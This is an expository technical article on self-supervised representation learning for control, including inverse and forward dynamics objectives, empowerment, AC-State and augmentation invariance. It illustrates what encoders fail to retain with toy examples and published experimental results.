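Inverse information fails in a different way. Suppose a car approaches a light that is red or green with equal probability, and in the training data it stops or goes at random. The car's position reveals which it did, and the car has no influence on the light, so inverse information is 1 bit whether or not the encoder keeps the colour. But if obeying the light earns 1 and disobeying it earns 0, a policy that doesn't see the colour averages 0.5 instead of 1. Rakelly and colleagues got the same two figures from value iteration in their counterexample.

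Even if the representation must also predict the immediate reward, it can still omit information needed to choose the best action. The encoder must distinguish a car that has run a red light from one that has crossed on green, because their rewards differ. But before the car crosses, the reward is 0 whether the light is red or green, so the encoder can still merge these two states, where the agent must choose whether to cross. As Rakelly points out, knowing which action connects two states isn't enough to choose the best action.

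Inverse information can also miss facts that depend on what the robot does. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives the example of six states in a ring, where one action moves forward and the other back. An encoder that merges each state with the one opposite has three symbols left. Moving forward and moving back still lead to different symbols, so the inverse model makes no errors. But if the states were rooms, the robot couldn't tell the kitchen from the bedroom opposite.

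Some methods therefore predict the first action from two representations that are several steps apart. That doesn't help in this ring, because every move takes the robot from an odd-numbered room to an even-numbered one or the reverse. The model is given the number of steps, and can use it to make up for the information lost by merging opposite rooms. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, show that multi-step prediction can fail in this way, however many steps it covers, whenever the robot can return to a state only at multiples of some fixed interval. They add a loss for predicting the next representation and prove that the combination recovers a complete description of what the robot can control. But their method can still merge opposite rooms in the ring, because the room number switches between odd and even at every step regardless of the action,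 so whether it is odd or even counts as uncontrollable. If the robot could also stand still, the room number would not always switch, and multi-step prediction would separate the rooms. The representation would still omit the colour of the traffic light, since these methods leave out uncontrollable facts by design.

### Catching fruit

Rakelly and colleagues tested the three objectives on images from *catcher*, a simple video game. The player moves a paddle left or right to catch a piece of fruit that falls from the top of the screen. Catching it earns a positive reward, missing it earns a negative one, and the game ends after one piece. The player cannot control the fruit, so an encoder trained on inverse information may leave it out.

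In a second version, *catcher-grip*, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. A single action controls the gripper, so when actions are random, its current state doesn't help predict its next one. An encoder trained on state-only information may therefore leave out the gripper.

They collected 50,000 transitions by playing at random, trained a separate encoder on them with each objective, and froze the encoders. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learned to play from each encoder's output, a list of 256 numbers. They also trained networks to predict the game state from this representation. The table shows these networks' errors for the objects that, in theory, the representation may lack, first on a plain background and then with ten coloured circles that change at random in every frame.

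| Game | Objective | Object | Plain background | Circles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catcher | Forward | Fruit | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Catcher | Inverse | Fruit | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Catcher-grip | Forward | Gripper | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Catcher-grip | State-only | Gripper | 0.46 | 0.50 |

With inverse information, the representation contained the paddle's position but not the fruit's precise position, and the policy learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. With state-only information, the error for the gripper was about the same as from guessing. The best the policy could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

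Forward information produced useful representations in both games, although an error of 0.30 for the gripper is far from perfect. On the plain background, policies trained on these representations did at least as well as those trained directly on images. Adding the circles widened the gaps between the objectives, and policies trained directly on images then did poorly in both games. Results were similar in a further test on catcher, where the circles bounced around the screen instead of changing at random.

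The result for inverse information is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rakelly and colleagues penalised the amount of information in that representation, adjusting the penalty so that action prediction got no worse. This favours maximisers that leave out the fruit. The representation trained on state-only information left out the gripper without any such penalty, so that result is better evidence that ordinary training can find a bad maximiser.

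Even when an expert player collected the training data, the encoder trained on inverse information still led to poor play. By the exact formula, representing the fruit would even lower the objective's value. An expert's moves depend on where the fruit is, so a representation that includes the fruit makes the action easier to predict. This reduces H(A|Z), and with it the information about the action that the next representation can add.

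Rakelly and colleagues also tested whether learning by trial and error caused the poor play. They trained networks to copy near-optimal action values computed from the true positions of the objects. The insufficient representations still led to poor play, even though the average error in the values was about the same as with sufficient representations. They suspect that small errors in a few states are enough to change what the policy does, in which case a low average error would not guarantee good play.

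### Why forward information is enough

The guarantee for forward information is strong. Any encoder that maximises it is Q∗-sufficient for every reward on states, including rewards that nobody has thought of yet. The proof can be short. Write S and S′ for the full current and next states. Since processing can't create information,

I(Z′; Z, A) ≤ I(S′; Z, A) ≤ I(S′; S, A)

An encoder that keeps everything reaches the value on the right, so every maximiser must reach it too, which makes both inequalities equalities. The second equality means that once Z and A are known, the full state gives no further information about the next state. So if a maximiser merges two states, each action must lead from both to the same next states with the same probabilities. From then on, the futures and expected rewards are identical. Misra, Henaff and colleagues had already defined this kind of similarity between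 states, which they called forward kinematic inseparability, in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

The proof requires the encoder to receive the full state, which a robot with one camera can't observe. The data must also cover every action in every state. Random play was enough for that in catcher, but a household robot that moved at random would take a very long time to cover a house. The proof also requires training to reach the exact maximum. In Sobal and colleagues' experiments, the JEPA models that lost the moving dot had also received the actions. A representation without the dot doesn't maximise forward information, so this result is consistent with the theorem, but it shows that training can stop far from the maximum even when the training loss is low.

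Rakelly and colleagues note that forward information can also be insufficient if the reward depends on the action as well as the state. Suppose a screen flashes a random colour and the robot earns a reward for pressing the matching button. If the next state contains no information about the colour or the result, an encoder can drop the colour without lowering its score.

Predicting further ahead can weaken the guarantee. In *TACO*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) predict the representation K steps ahead from the current one and the actions in between, and state that this is sufficient for any K. For K = 1 this is forward information, but for larger K the claim has a simple counterexample. Suppose the screen shows a random colour, the robot presses a button, a lamp lights up if the button matches, and then the machine resets. With K = 1, the colour and the action predict the lamp, so the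 encoder must keep the colour. With K = 2, the colour has no effect on the state two steps later, and neither the colour nor the lamp can be predicted two steps ahead. An encoder can therefore drop both and still reach the best score, but a policy that uses this encoder can only guess which button to press.

The method still works well in practice. Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 40% on nine difficult Control Suite tasks after a million steps, using K = 1 or 3. They also trained the encoder to predict rewards and to match shifted copies of the same image, so the gain doesn't come from prediction alone.

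### The price of serving every reward

A representation that maximises forward information has to retain everything that is predictable. Rakelly points out that for a car, this includes whatever is in view beside the road, even if it has no bearing on driving. In the corridors, the representation would include both the wet-floor sign and the poster. With enough capacity this is only wasteful, but Rakelly and colleagues warn that an encoder with limited capacity might represent a complex moving background instead of the fruit.

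They ask whether a smaller representation could also be sufficient for every reward. An early version of the paper conjectures that it could not, while the conference version leaves the question open. With Q∗ counting rewards from the next state onwards, as in their proof, the answer is yes, but the saving is small. Take any function f of the state and set the reward to

r(s) = f(s) − γ maxₐ E[f(s′) | s, a]

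where γ is the discount on later rewards. Q∗(s, a) is then the expected value of f in the next state. Since f can be anything, an encoder that is Q∗-sufficient for every reward can merge two states only if each action leads from both to the same next states with the same probabilities. It may merge the lit lamp with the unlit one, because the machine resets after both, although merging them lowers forward information. But it can't drop the poster, which is still there in the next state. An encoder has to keep the poster because it must serve every possible reward, so a better formula wouldn't remove this cost.

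Engineers who expect the robot's tasks to depend only on what it can control may prefer an encoder that ignores everything else. Ivashkov and colleagues trained an encoder with inverse dynamics and a forward prediction loss on images of two dots, one of which moved at random, and the encoder ignored that dot. They acknowledge that such an encoder may discard information that later tasks need, but consider this desirable. Adding action prediction to a model that already predicts forwards can also improve planning. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that it raised planning success on Push-T, a simulated block-pushing task, from 9.1% to 77.2% when the scene's appearance varied across 24 versions.

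*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) divides the representation into a part that should predict the action and a part that should not, and plans with only the first part. Byrd, Wright and Ha compared it with LeWorldModel, which predicts forwards without an inverse loss, and with Ivashkov and colleagues' model. The table shows planning success with a clean image and with two coloured rectangles added at its edges.

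| Task | Image | LeWorldModel | Ivashkov and colleagues | Byrd and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | Clean | 96% | 83% | 78% |
| Push-T | Rectangles | 1% | 86% | 87% |
| Reacher | Clean | 86% | 66% | 61% |
| Reacher | Rectangles | 7% | 10% | 48% |

The models that predict actions did worse on clean images, but on Push-T they did far better once the rectangles appeared. On Reacher, only the divided representation kept much of its success. These tasks suit the approach because the rectangles are irrelevant and the robot can move everything that matters. In catcher, the fruit matters but actions can't move it, so it would belong in the part of the representation that the planner ignores.

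## Empowerment and control: encoders that keep what the robot can move

In the catching game, inverse information lost the fruit because no action could move it. Some roboticists deliberately favour what a robot can affect, and score its senses by how much of its own influence the robot can notice through them. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) develops a measure of this influence called *empowerment*, which the three had introduced in 2005.

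### Sensors as the far end of a channel

Think of the world as a noisy telephone line. The robot sends a message by choosing motor commands, and the line delivers something to its sensors. If A is a sequence of n commands and S is the sensor reading afterwards, n-step empowerment is the capacity of that line:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

The maximum is over all probability distributions over commands. *Empowerment* (2013) points out that the distribution that reaches the maximum is not how the robot behaves. The score therefore depends on the robot's body and surroundings, but not on its current policy. It also depends on which sensors count towards S. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that empowerment measures influence on the world if S is the entire state of the world, but only influence on the robot's location if S is just a location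 sensor.

Most work uses empowerment to choose actions that lead to states where it is high. Klyubin and colleagues instead held the available actions fixed and used simulated evolution to vary the sensor. Their agent lived on a grid with a signal source in the middle, and at each step could stay or move to a neighbouring cell. A sensor consisted of up to 20 sampling points around the agent and reported which of them had the strongest signal. A sensor's fitness was the agent's 4-step empowerment minus a small penalty for each point. For agents that started up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were blobs of points that roughly captured the agent's displacement from the source. From 12 cells on, they were arcs that captured only the direction of that displacement.

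The program's sensors came to measure position and direction without anyone specifying those quantities, so empowerment can produce sensible sensors without a task. But Klyubin and colleagues expect senses to degenerate over evolution if actions can't affect their readings, because processing information uses energy. Applied to a household robot, this criterion would remove the smoke detector, since the robot's actions don't normally affect its reading.

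### An echo that no sensor can beat

If the household robot has four commands (stay, or roll one step forward, left or right), a sensor that counts wheel movements distinguishes all four, so it scores 2 bits. A sensor that detects a person in the next room scores 0, because the robot's commands don't change how likely each reading is. A wire that sends the last command from the motor controller back to the robot's computer also scores 2 bits, although it carries no information about the world.

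No sensor can do better, because

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A|S) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ 4 = 2

Over longer horizons, the wire can even give higher empowerment than the wheel sensor. After four steps, the robot can be in 25 different places, and the wheel sensor can distinguish only those places, since moving left then forward ends in the same place as moving forward then left. A wire that stores the last four commands can distinguish all 256 sequences.

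| Sensor | 1-step empowerment | 4-step empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total wheel movement | 2 bits | 4.6 bits |
| Person in the next room | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Echo of the commands | 2 bits | 8 bits |

Likewise, if the echo is among the sensor readings, an encoder that copies it and discards everything else gets the best possible score.

The person detector adds some empowerment if people get in the robot's way. Suppose that somebody blocks the path half the time, and the forward command then has the same result as staying. Without knowing whether the path is blocked, the robot has 1.70 bits of empowerment. If it knows, it has 2 bits when the path is free and 1.58 when it is blocked, an average of 1.79. Klyubin and colleagues call this average *contextual empowerment*. The detector now adds 0.09 bits as context for the robot's actions, rather than as a sensor the robot can influence.

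They tested the idea on a Sony AIBO robot dog that lay on a desk, tilted its head at random and measured the distance ahead with an infrared sensor. Occasionally, someone put a book in front of it. The researchers searched for a two-state memory, updated from the robot's actions and readings, that maximized empowerment. Where knowing about the book would have raised empowerment significantly, the best memories tended to raise it almost as much, so the robot had in effect learned to detect the book without labels. However, this objective doesn't reward detecting a person who stands beside the robot's path, because the person doesn't change the outcomes of the robot's actions, even if the robot is carrying hot tea and should slow down.

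### Training an encoder with empowerment

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) examines what an encoder learns from maximising empowerment. The robot learns a set of labelled policies, called skills, and a network predicts which skill it used from separate encodings of the start and end states. Accurate predictions mean that the skills have distinguishable outcomes. The start encoding has to capture what the robot can do next, and the end encoding has to capture how the robot reached the end state.

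The start and end encodings can differ. If a door is randomly locked or open when the robot arrives, the same actions lead to both situations, so the end encoding merges them. The robot can get through only when the door is open, so the start encoding keeps the two situations apart.

Bastankhah and colleagues distinguish uncontrollable features that affect what the robot can do, such as a person in the doorway, from those that don't, such as a television. They prove that both encodings ignore the television if the policies and encodings are as simple as possible. In three simulated environments with added noise, the learned representation varied at least roughly a thousand times more with the real state than with the noise, even though the training didn't enforce simplicity.

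Their guarantee for the person in the doorway is weaker than it sounds. They prove that the end encoding keeps every control-relevant feature if these features evolve deterministically and if, for any two combinations of them, the robot can reach both in n steps from the same starting state. But the robot doesn't influence the person. If the person moves deterministically, the starting state determines where they will be n steps later, so no starting state can lead to both a blocked doorway and a free one. The conditions can hold only if the control-relevant features that the robot doesn't influence never vary.

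### Recovering the action from two images

Channel capacity is hard to compute for camera images, but training a network to guess the action is easy. Ivashkov and colleagues build their sensorimotor world model on this. To the forward loss, the squared error in predicting the next representation, they add λ times an inverse loss, the average of

‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

where h is the inverse model. A collapsed encoder leaves this loss at the variance of the actions. Any lower value requires the representation to contain some information about what the robot did.

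The weight λ has to suit the environment. Ivashkov and colleagues used 0.1 for TwoRoom, a navigation task, and 30 for Push-T. With the value that was best for TwoRoom, planning performance in Reacher was nearly random. The researchers chose the weights by measuring planning success, so the choice used some task information.

An echo of the robot's commands would also defeat this objective. Suppose a display in the camera's view shows the last command, and the encoder encodes only what the display shows. Then zₜ₊₁ = aₜ, so the inverse model can read the action from zₜ₊₁, the forward model can return the action it was given, and both losses are zero.

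### Dots and triangles

Without such a shortcut, the encoder does learn about the world in simple cases. In the first test, each image showed one dot, and the action was the dot's displacement. Two directions in the 64-number representation held almost all of the variance, and a square grid of dot positions became a nearly square grid in the representation. Without the inverse loss, the encoder mapped every position to the same point.

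Ivashkov and colleagues then varied what the actions controlled. The representation had four significant directions when two dots had separate controls, and two when the dots moved together. It also had two when the second dot moved at random, because representing that dot can't reduce the inverse loss and adds to the forward loss.

However, this explanation depends on the scale of the encoder's outputs, which the objective doesn't fix. If the encoder shrinks its outputs by a factor of 100, the forward loss shrinks by a factor of 10,000, and the inverse model can undo the scaling. An encoder that keeps the random dot can therefore get arbitrarily close to the best score, so the clean result must be partly due to the training process.

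The triangle test shows the effect of the action list most directly. In every version, a lopsided triangle moved and turned at random. The versions differed only in which of these changes counted as actions. After training, the encoder was frozen and a decoder was trained to redraw the image from its output. With no actions, the encoder collapsed and the decoder drew an average of all positions. When the actions included movement but not rotation, the decoder drew a round blur in the right place. When they included both, it drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way.

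### Planning with the result

In the planning tests, the robot had 50 steps to reach a situation shown in a goal image. On OGBench-Cube, in which a simulated arm moves a cube on a table, the sensorimotor model succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for a model with LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty in place of the inverse loss. On the three two-dimensional tasks, the two models did about equally well.

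The 25-point gap is weak evidence for two reasons. First, Ivashkov and colleagues gave both models one image at a time, whereas the original LeWorldModel uses three on this task. Byrd and colleagues list its published success rate as 74%. Second, Byrd and colleagues found that success on the cube task did not change when they moved the camera so the robot was out of view. The actions on this task specify where the gripper should go, and a separate program works out the joint movements, so the planner needs a good encoding of the goal image but hardly needs to see where the arm is now.

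They therefore tried a task in which the arm has to move a cube it already holds, with commands that set the joints directly, and added 16 moving rectangles at the edges of the image. When anything within 6 cm of the goal counted as success, the sensorimotor model reached 79% and LeWorldModel 55%. With a 2 cm limit, which required precise perception, the advantage of predicting actions disappeared, and the two models reached 22% and 21%.

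Push-T reveals a different weakness. A round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into place, and Ivashkov and colleagues tested how well probes could recover the block's orientation. (A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.)

| Probe | Sensorimotor model | Gaussian penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.664 | 0.931 |
| Two-layer network | 0.882 | 0.987 |

An encoder trained on actions could score nearly as well without representing the block, even though the robot can turn the block and the task is about it. The inverse model predicts which command the robot gave, and the pusher's own movement mostly reveals that. Information about the block improves the forward model's predictions only when the block gets in the pusher's way. The inverse loss rewards the encoder for keeping evidence of the action, and that evidence can leave out things the action changes.

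The inverse loss doesn't always prevent collapse, either. In Byrd and colleagues' tests with two moving rectangles, the sensorimotor model had a low success rate on Reacher, and almost all the variance in its representation lay along one direction. With 64 rectangles, its success rate on Push-T fell to 27%, compared with 57% for their own model.

That model plans with only the controllable part of its representation, and its encoder learns to stop a second network from predicting the action from the other part. Oddly, it did better on Push-T with two rectangles than without them. Byrd and colleagues suspect that clean images contained nothing uncontrollable to put in the other part, so the encoder put useful information there and the planner couldn't use it. Probes support this, since the controllable part contained more information about the block when the model had trained with rectangles.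 The design assumes that nothing uncontrollable affects what the robot controls. Byrd and colleagues say the model would have to be extended for cases such as a person working next to the robot.

### Is losing the traffic light a feature?

Ivashkov and colleagues describe it as an advantage that their encoder may discard information unrelated to the training actions. In the example of the traffic light that the car can't change, inverse information was the same with or without the colour. Under their objective, however, the best encoder leaves the colour out if the car and the light both behave at random, because representing it only adds forward error.

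A traffic light and a flashing shop sign both change unpredictably, and neither responds to the car. Without task information, nothing in the objective distinguishes them, and leaving out both gives a small representation that is easy to plan with. Calling this a feature assumes that future rewards will depend only on things the robot can affect. That assumption is reasonable for an arm that has to move a cube to a marked spot. It is wrong for a car, and the mistake won't show up in the training loss.

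If a barrier came down with the red light and stayed down for a while, the command to go would move the car on green but not on red. The forward model would then need information about the barrier to predict the car's position. So the objective can favour representing uncontrollable things that physically stop the robot, but not rules it is merely supposed to follow.

The guess is also about what the robot will be able to move in the future. If the robot couldn't turn a triangle during training, the encoder has discarded the triangle's orientation, and if engineers later add a motor that turns it, they will have to train the encoder again.

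### Predicting the first of several actions

Predicting an action from consecutive images rewards only effects that are immediately visible. Efroni, Misra and colleagues considered effects over several steps in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021), and introduced the formal setting that most later work uses. In this setting, the world has a controllable part, which depends on the robot's actions, and an *exogenous* part, which evolves by itself and never affects the controllable part. Their algorithm provably filters out the exogenous part when the controllable part is nearly deterministic. But it requires every episode to start in the same controllable state, which is impractical for most robots.

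Lamb, Islam and colleagues removed that requirement in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. Their method, AC-State, takes two images k steps apart and minimises

−log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

where f is the encoder, aₜ is only the first of the k actions, and k varies from 1 to a maximum K. This already defeats the display that shows the last command. After two steps the display has overwritten the first command, so the encoder has to look at where the robot went. (A display that lists the last K commands would still work as a shortcut.)

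An encoder that copied the entire image would also minimise this loss, so AC-State looks for the one with the fewest distinct outputs among those that minimise it. Lamb and colleagues set out to prove that this encoder recovers exactly the controllable state, with nothing missing and nothing added. The theorem has a long list of conditions:

- There are finitely many controllable states, and each action has a definite result in each of them.
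- The robot can get from any controllable state to any other within D steps.
- Each image fully determines the state.
- The data cover every action in every controllable state, and the policy that collected them ignored the exogenous part.

Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes continuous control and irreversible accidents, and makes it infeasible to cover a robot that handles several objects, because there are too many combinations. They want the representation to include obstacles that block the arm, and a fixed obstacle fits their model. But a person who walks around the arm and sometimes blocks it doesn't fit, because the person moves independently and still affects what the robot can do. Even when all the conditions hold, the representation is sufficient only for rewards that don't depend on the exogenous part.

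AC-State worked well on a small problem with real images. A robot arm moved among nine positions for six hours, in front of a television, flashing lights and people walking past. AC-State identified all nine positions, and a decoder trained on its output drew the arm correctly and left the television blank. An encoder trained on single steps merged three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts. An autoencoder merged positions that looked similar.

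### Counterexamples and repairs

AC-State fails in periodic worlds, but Levine and colleagues found that looking D steps ahead can also be too short in worlds that aren't periodic. One of their examples has four states, which we can picture as rooms. From the hall, going left takes the robot through the pantry and the cellar, then back to the hall. Going right takes it through the study and back to the hall. The robot's choice matters only in the hall. The longest trip between two rooms takes three steps, so D = 3.

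Suppose the robot starts in the hall and the model has to guess whether it first went left or right. After one or three steps, the robot may be in the study but not the cellar, and after two steps, in the cellar but not the study. The model knows the number of steps, so with at most three steps it never has to tell the two rooms apart, and AC-State merges them. Adding a forward loss doesn't prevent this, because both rooms lead to the hall. After four steps, the robot can be in the study only if it first went left and in the cellar only if it first went right, so the encoder must now separate them.

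The model can separate two states only if there is a starting point from which the robot can reach both in the same number of steps. Levine and colleagues prove that if such a starting point exists, there is one from which the robot can reach both within 2D² + D steps, or 210 steps for D = 10. They also construct worlds in which AC-State fails with any horizon shorter than about D²/2. An image taken so many steps later usually contains very little information about the first action, so the loss may require a great deal of data to separate the states.

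*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) extends the idea to continuous states. Its inverse model recovers a sequence of H actions from the first and last states. For linear systems, the encoder is guaranteed to keep every direction in which the robot can move the state within H steps, provided that the inverse model makes no errors and the actions are varied enough. These include unstable directions, such as the lean of a pole that will fall unless the robot corrects it. But zero error is possible only if different action sequences from the same starting state end in different states. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a robot that can reach the same spot by going left then forward or forward then left, though the loss may still be useful.

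None of these repairs helps if the data come from a policy that reacts to exogenous things. Bastankhah and colleagues found that AC-State's representation then includes noise. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) points out that a multi-step inverse score remains vulnerable to distractors correlated with what the actions influence, and proposes choosing actions at random to break the correlation. In the traffic light example, this repair would make the encoder less likely to keep the light's colour. When a careful driver collects the data, the colour helps predict what the driver did, so an encoder may keep it if the car's movement leaves some doubt, for instance after a gentle touch on the brake. When the car drives at random, the colour no longer helps predict the action, so the objective doesn't reward keeping it.

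## Invariance: features trained to ignore colour, rotation or position

Training an encoder to predict actions can remove colour as a side effect, but engineers can also do so on purpose. They recolour the training images at random and train the encoder to give every version of an image the same representation. Researchers call such alterations *augmentations*, and other common ones are cropping, flipping and blurring.

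Most of these methods use the matching game, in which two altered copies of one photograph form the right pair and copies of other photographs are the wrong candidates. Barlow Twins and VICReg don't use wrong candidates, but they also train the encoder to represent the two copies similarly. Recolouring makes the game harder, because two crops of the same photograph usually share their colours, and an encoder could match them by colour without representing any objects. The choice of which video frames to compare, as with the dot on a fixed background, also determines what the encoder ignores.

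The cost of invariance takes two lines to state. Let t be an alteration, such as swapping red and green:

If f(t(o)) = f(o) for every image o,
then π(f(t(o))) = π(f(o)) for every policy π.

If an encoder gives an image and its altered copy the same representation, a policy that relies on that representation can't act differently on the two. This is useful when the alteration changes the colour of kitchen tiles, but a problem when it changes the colour of a traffic light. Similarly, an encoder that is invariant to flipping gives a scene and its mirror image the same representation, so the robot can't tell whether to reach left or right for a cup.

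### Ripe and unripe fruit

Suppose a robot must pick ripe fruit and leave unripe fruit. The two are equally common and differ only in colour, and the encoder is colour-blind. Since the policy receives the same numbers either way, it picks with the same probability q in both cases. It is right about ripe fruit with probability q and about unripe fruit with probability 1 − q, so its accuracy is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

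More training can't change this. If 70% of the fruit were ripe, the best policy would pick everything and be right 70% of the time.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove the general version in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*. They group images that the alteration can turn into one another. An invariant classifier gives every image in a group the same answer, so it does best by choosing the most common correct answer and gets the other images wrong. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) had earlier stated this as a ceiling on accuracy, equal to the average share of the majority answer across groups.

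High overall accuracy can hide the problem. If only one object in ten is a fruit and the robot should leave everything else alone, the colour-blind robot can be right about all the other objects and half the fruit, which gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

Invariance is useful when the task allows it, because the robot then needs fewer labelled examples. Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, consider all tasks whose answers the augmentations preserve. With an ideal invariant encoder, a classifier needs only one labelled example from each group of equivalent images. For m groups and n random examples, they give the worst-case expected error as

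(1 − 1/m)ⁿ

With 20 examples, the formula gives an error of 82% for 100 groups but 12% for 10. They conclude that augmentations should be as strong as possible while preserving the labels, but which augmentations preserve the labels depends on the task. If every image is in one group, the formula gives an error of zero, because a collapsed encoder is ideal for tasks in which every image has the same answer.

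### Which way is up

The 50% ceiling applies to exact invariance, which training only approximates. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured how much information an augmentation removes in practice. They trained encoders on about 125,000 photographs in 100 classes, using MoCo, a standard version of the matching game. Then they froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict whether a photograph was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

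The classifier reached 61.1% accuracy with the ordinary encoder, but only 43.3% when random rotation was among the augmentations. Accuracy at naming the object also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%. Guessing the rotation would be right 25% of the time, so some information about rotation survived. This is probably because the loss applies to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, while the classifier uses the features before it.

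Xiao and colleagues' method, leave-one-out contrastive learning, gives the encoder several projection heads. One head is trained to ignore every augmentation, and each of the others to ignore all but one. Suppose the first copy of a photograph is reddened and turned on its side. The colour head is trained to match it with a copy that has the same reddening but a different rotation, and to distinguish it from copies of the same photograph with other colours. Because all the heads share the encoder, it has to retain both colour and rotation. With this method, accuracy on the rotation task was 65.2%, higher than without rotated images.

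They then trained a version with heads for colour, rotation and texture, and gave classifiers the features from different heads. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on the original 100 classes, on 1,010 species of plants and animals, and on photographs damaged by effects such as noise, blur and weather.

| Features given to the classifier | 100 classes | Species | Damaged photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
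| Invariant to all three | 78.5% | 38.5% | 48.0% |
| With colour added | 79.7% | 42.9% | 47.1% |
| With rotation added | 81.5% | 41.4% | 52.6% |
| With texture added | 80.3% | 43.0% | 44.1% |
| With all three added | 82.2% | 45.9% | 48.0% |

Colour and texture help a classifier tell species apart, but texture hurts classification when photographs are damaged. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the classifier relied too heavily on texture because it learned from clean photographs, where texture is a strong cue. Keeping a feature available can therefore do harm, even when the classifier has labels to learn from.

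Part of the gain came from having more heads. An ordinary MoCo encoder with the same augmentations and extra heads reached 43.4% on species classification, so separating the invariances added only 2.5 points. The rotation test is better evidence for the method. Xiao and colleagues did not give cropping, flipping and blurring separate heads, so their encoder still learns to treat left and right alike.

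### A digit over a photograph

Augmentations determine what two views of a scene share, and training to match the views can reward only those shared features. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, tested this with videos of a handwritten digit moving over a fixed photograph. The first view was the first ten frames. The second was a single image that shared the digit, its position, the background or some combination of these with a later frame, with everything else chosen at random. They froze the encoder and trained linear readers for three tasks. Random guessing of the digit or the class of background gives an error of about 90%.

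| What the views shared | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |
| Trained with labels | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.93 |

Each task had its own best views. When the views shared everything, the representation didn't suit all three tasks, because the encoder matched views by their background and lost the digit. Even when the views didn't share a background, sharing position as well as the digit hardly improved predictions of position. Leaving the colours of training images unchanged therefore doesn't guarantee that an encoder will keep the colour of fruit.

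Tian and colleagues conclude that the best views share as little information as possible while each keeps everything the task needs. In symbols, with y as the correct answer for image x, they minimise

I(v₁; v₂), subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

Without the condition on y, the best views would share nothing. Tian and colleagues still tried to learn views without labels, by training a network to transform an image's colours and split the result into two views with little in common. Results varied widely between runs, which they attribute to the network having no information about the task. For images in a colour format that separates brightness from colour, the learned views lowered classification accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%. Using 5,000 labelled images to guide the choice of views raised accuracy to 87.0%.

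Engineers who know the task can choose good augmentations by hand. Tian and colleagues reached 73.0% on ImageNet with their own set, compared with 56.5% for an early method with weaker augmentations. More data may also reduce the number of augmentations needed. *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) cites work in which cropping alone was enough for state-of-the-art features, given sufficient data. Dropping recolouring would remove the pressure to ignore colour. But the same paper cites evidence that recognising poses and recognising classes benefit from opposite augmentations. Cropping can also hurt robot perception, since even small random shifts made performance worse on tiny targets.

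### Different images, identical outputs

Networks can also become invariant to features that their designers did not intend them to ignore. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) looked for pairs of images that a person would classify differently but that produce the same output from a network. They built an ImageNet classifier that is invertible except at the last step, where it uses 1,000 of its internal numbers, one per class, and discards the rest. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one image with the discarded numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. They also found similar pairs for an ordinary network using a search method.

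Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to the training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to identify the class, but not for using any more. They demonstrated this by adding one pixel to each handwritten digit in MNIST, at a location that indicated the digit's class. A standard network made no errors on the training images. When they removed the pixel, the network's error rose to 73.8%, although the digits were as legible as before. In a second version, background textures indicated the class, and the error was 87.8% when the textures were random.

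Their remedy is to train a second classifier to identify the digit from the discarded numbers, while training the network to make that classifier fail. For the invertible network, this reduced the error on images without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%. But the remedy needs labels, so it can't preserve information that nobody has labelled. Training a network to withstand small changes to its input doesn't help. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), classifiers trained that way were more vulnerable to changes that alter an image's meaning but not the classifier's output.

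### Features that change predictably

An alternative to several heads is to let the representation change with the image, but in a regular way. An encoder is *equivariant* if, for each alteration t, there is a fixed operation T such that

f(t(o)) = T(f(o)) for every image o

For example, shifting an image's colours might always rotate its representation by the same angle. Invariance is the special case in which T leaves the representation unchanged. A constant encoder also satisfies the formula, so training has to ensure that the representation changes.

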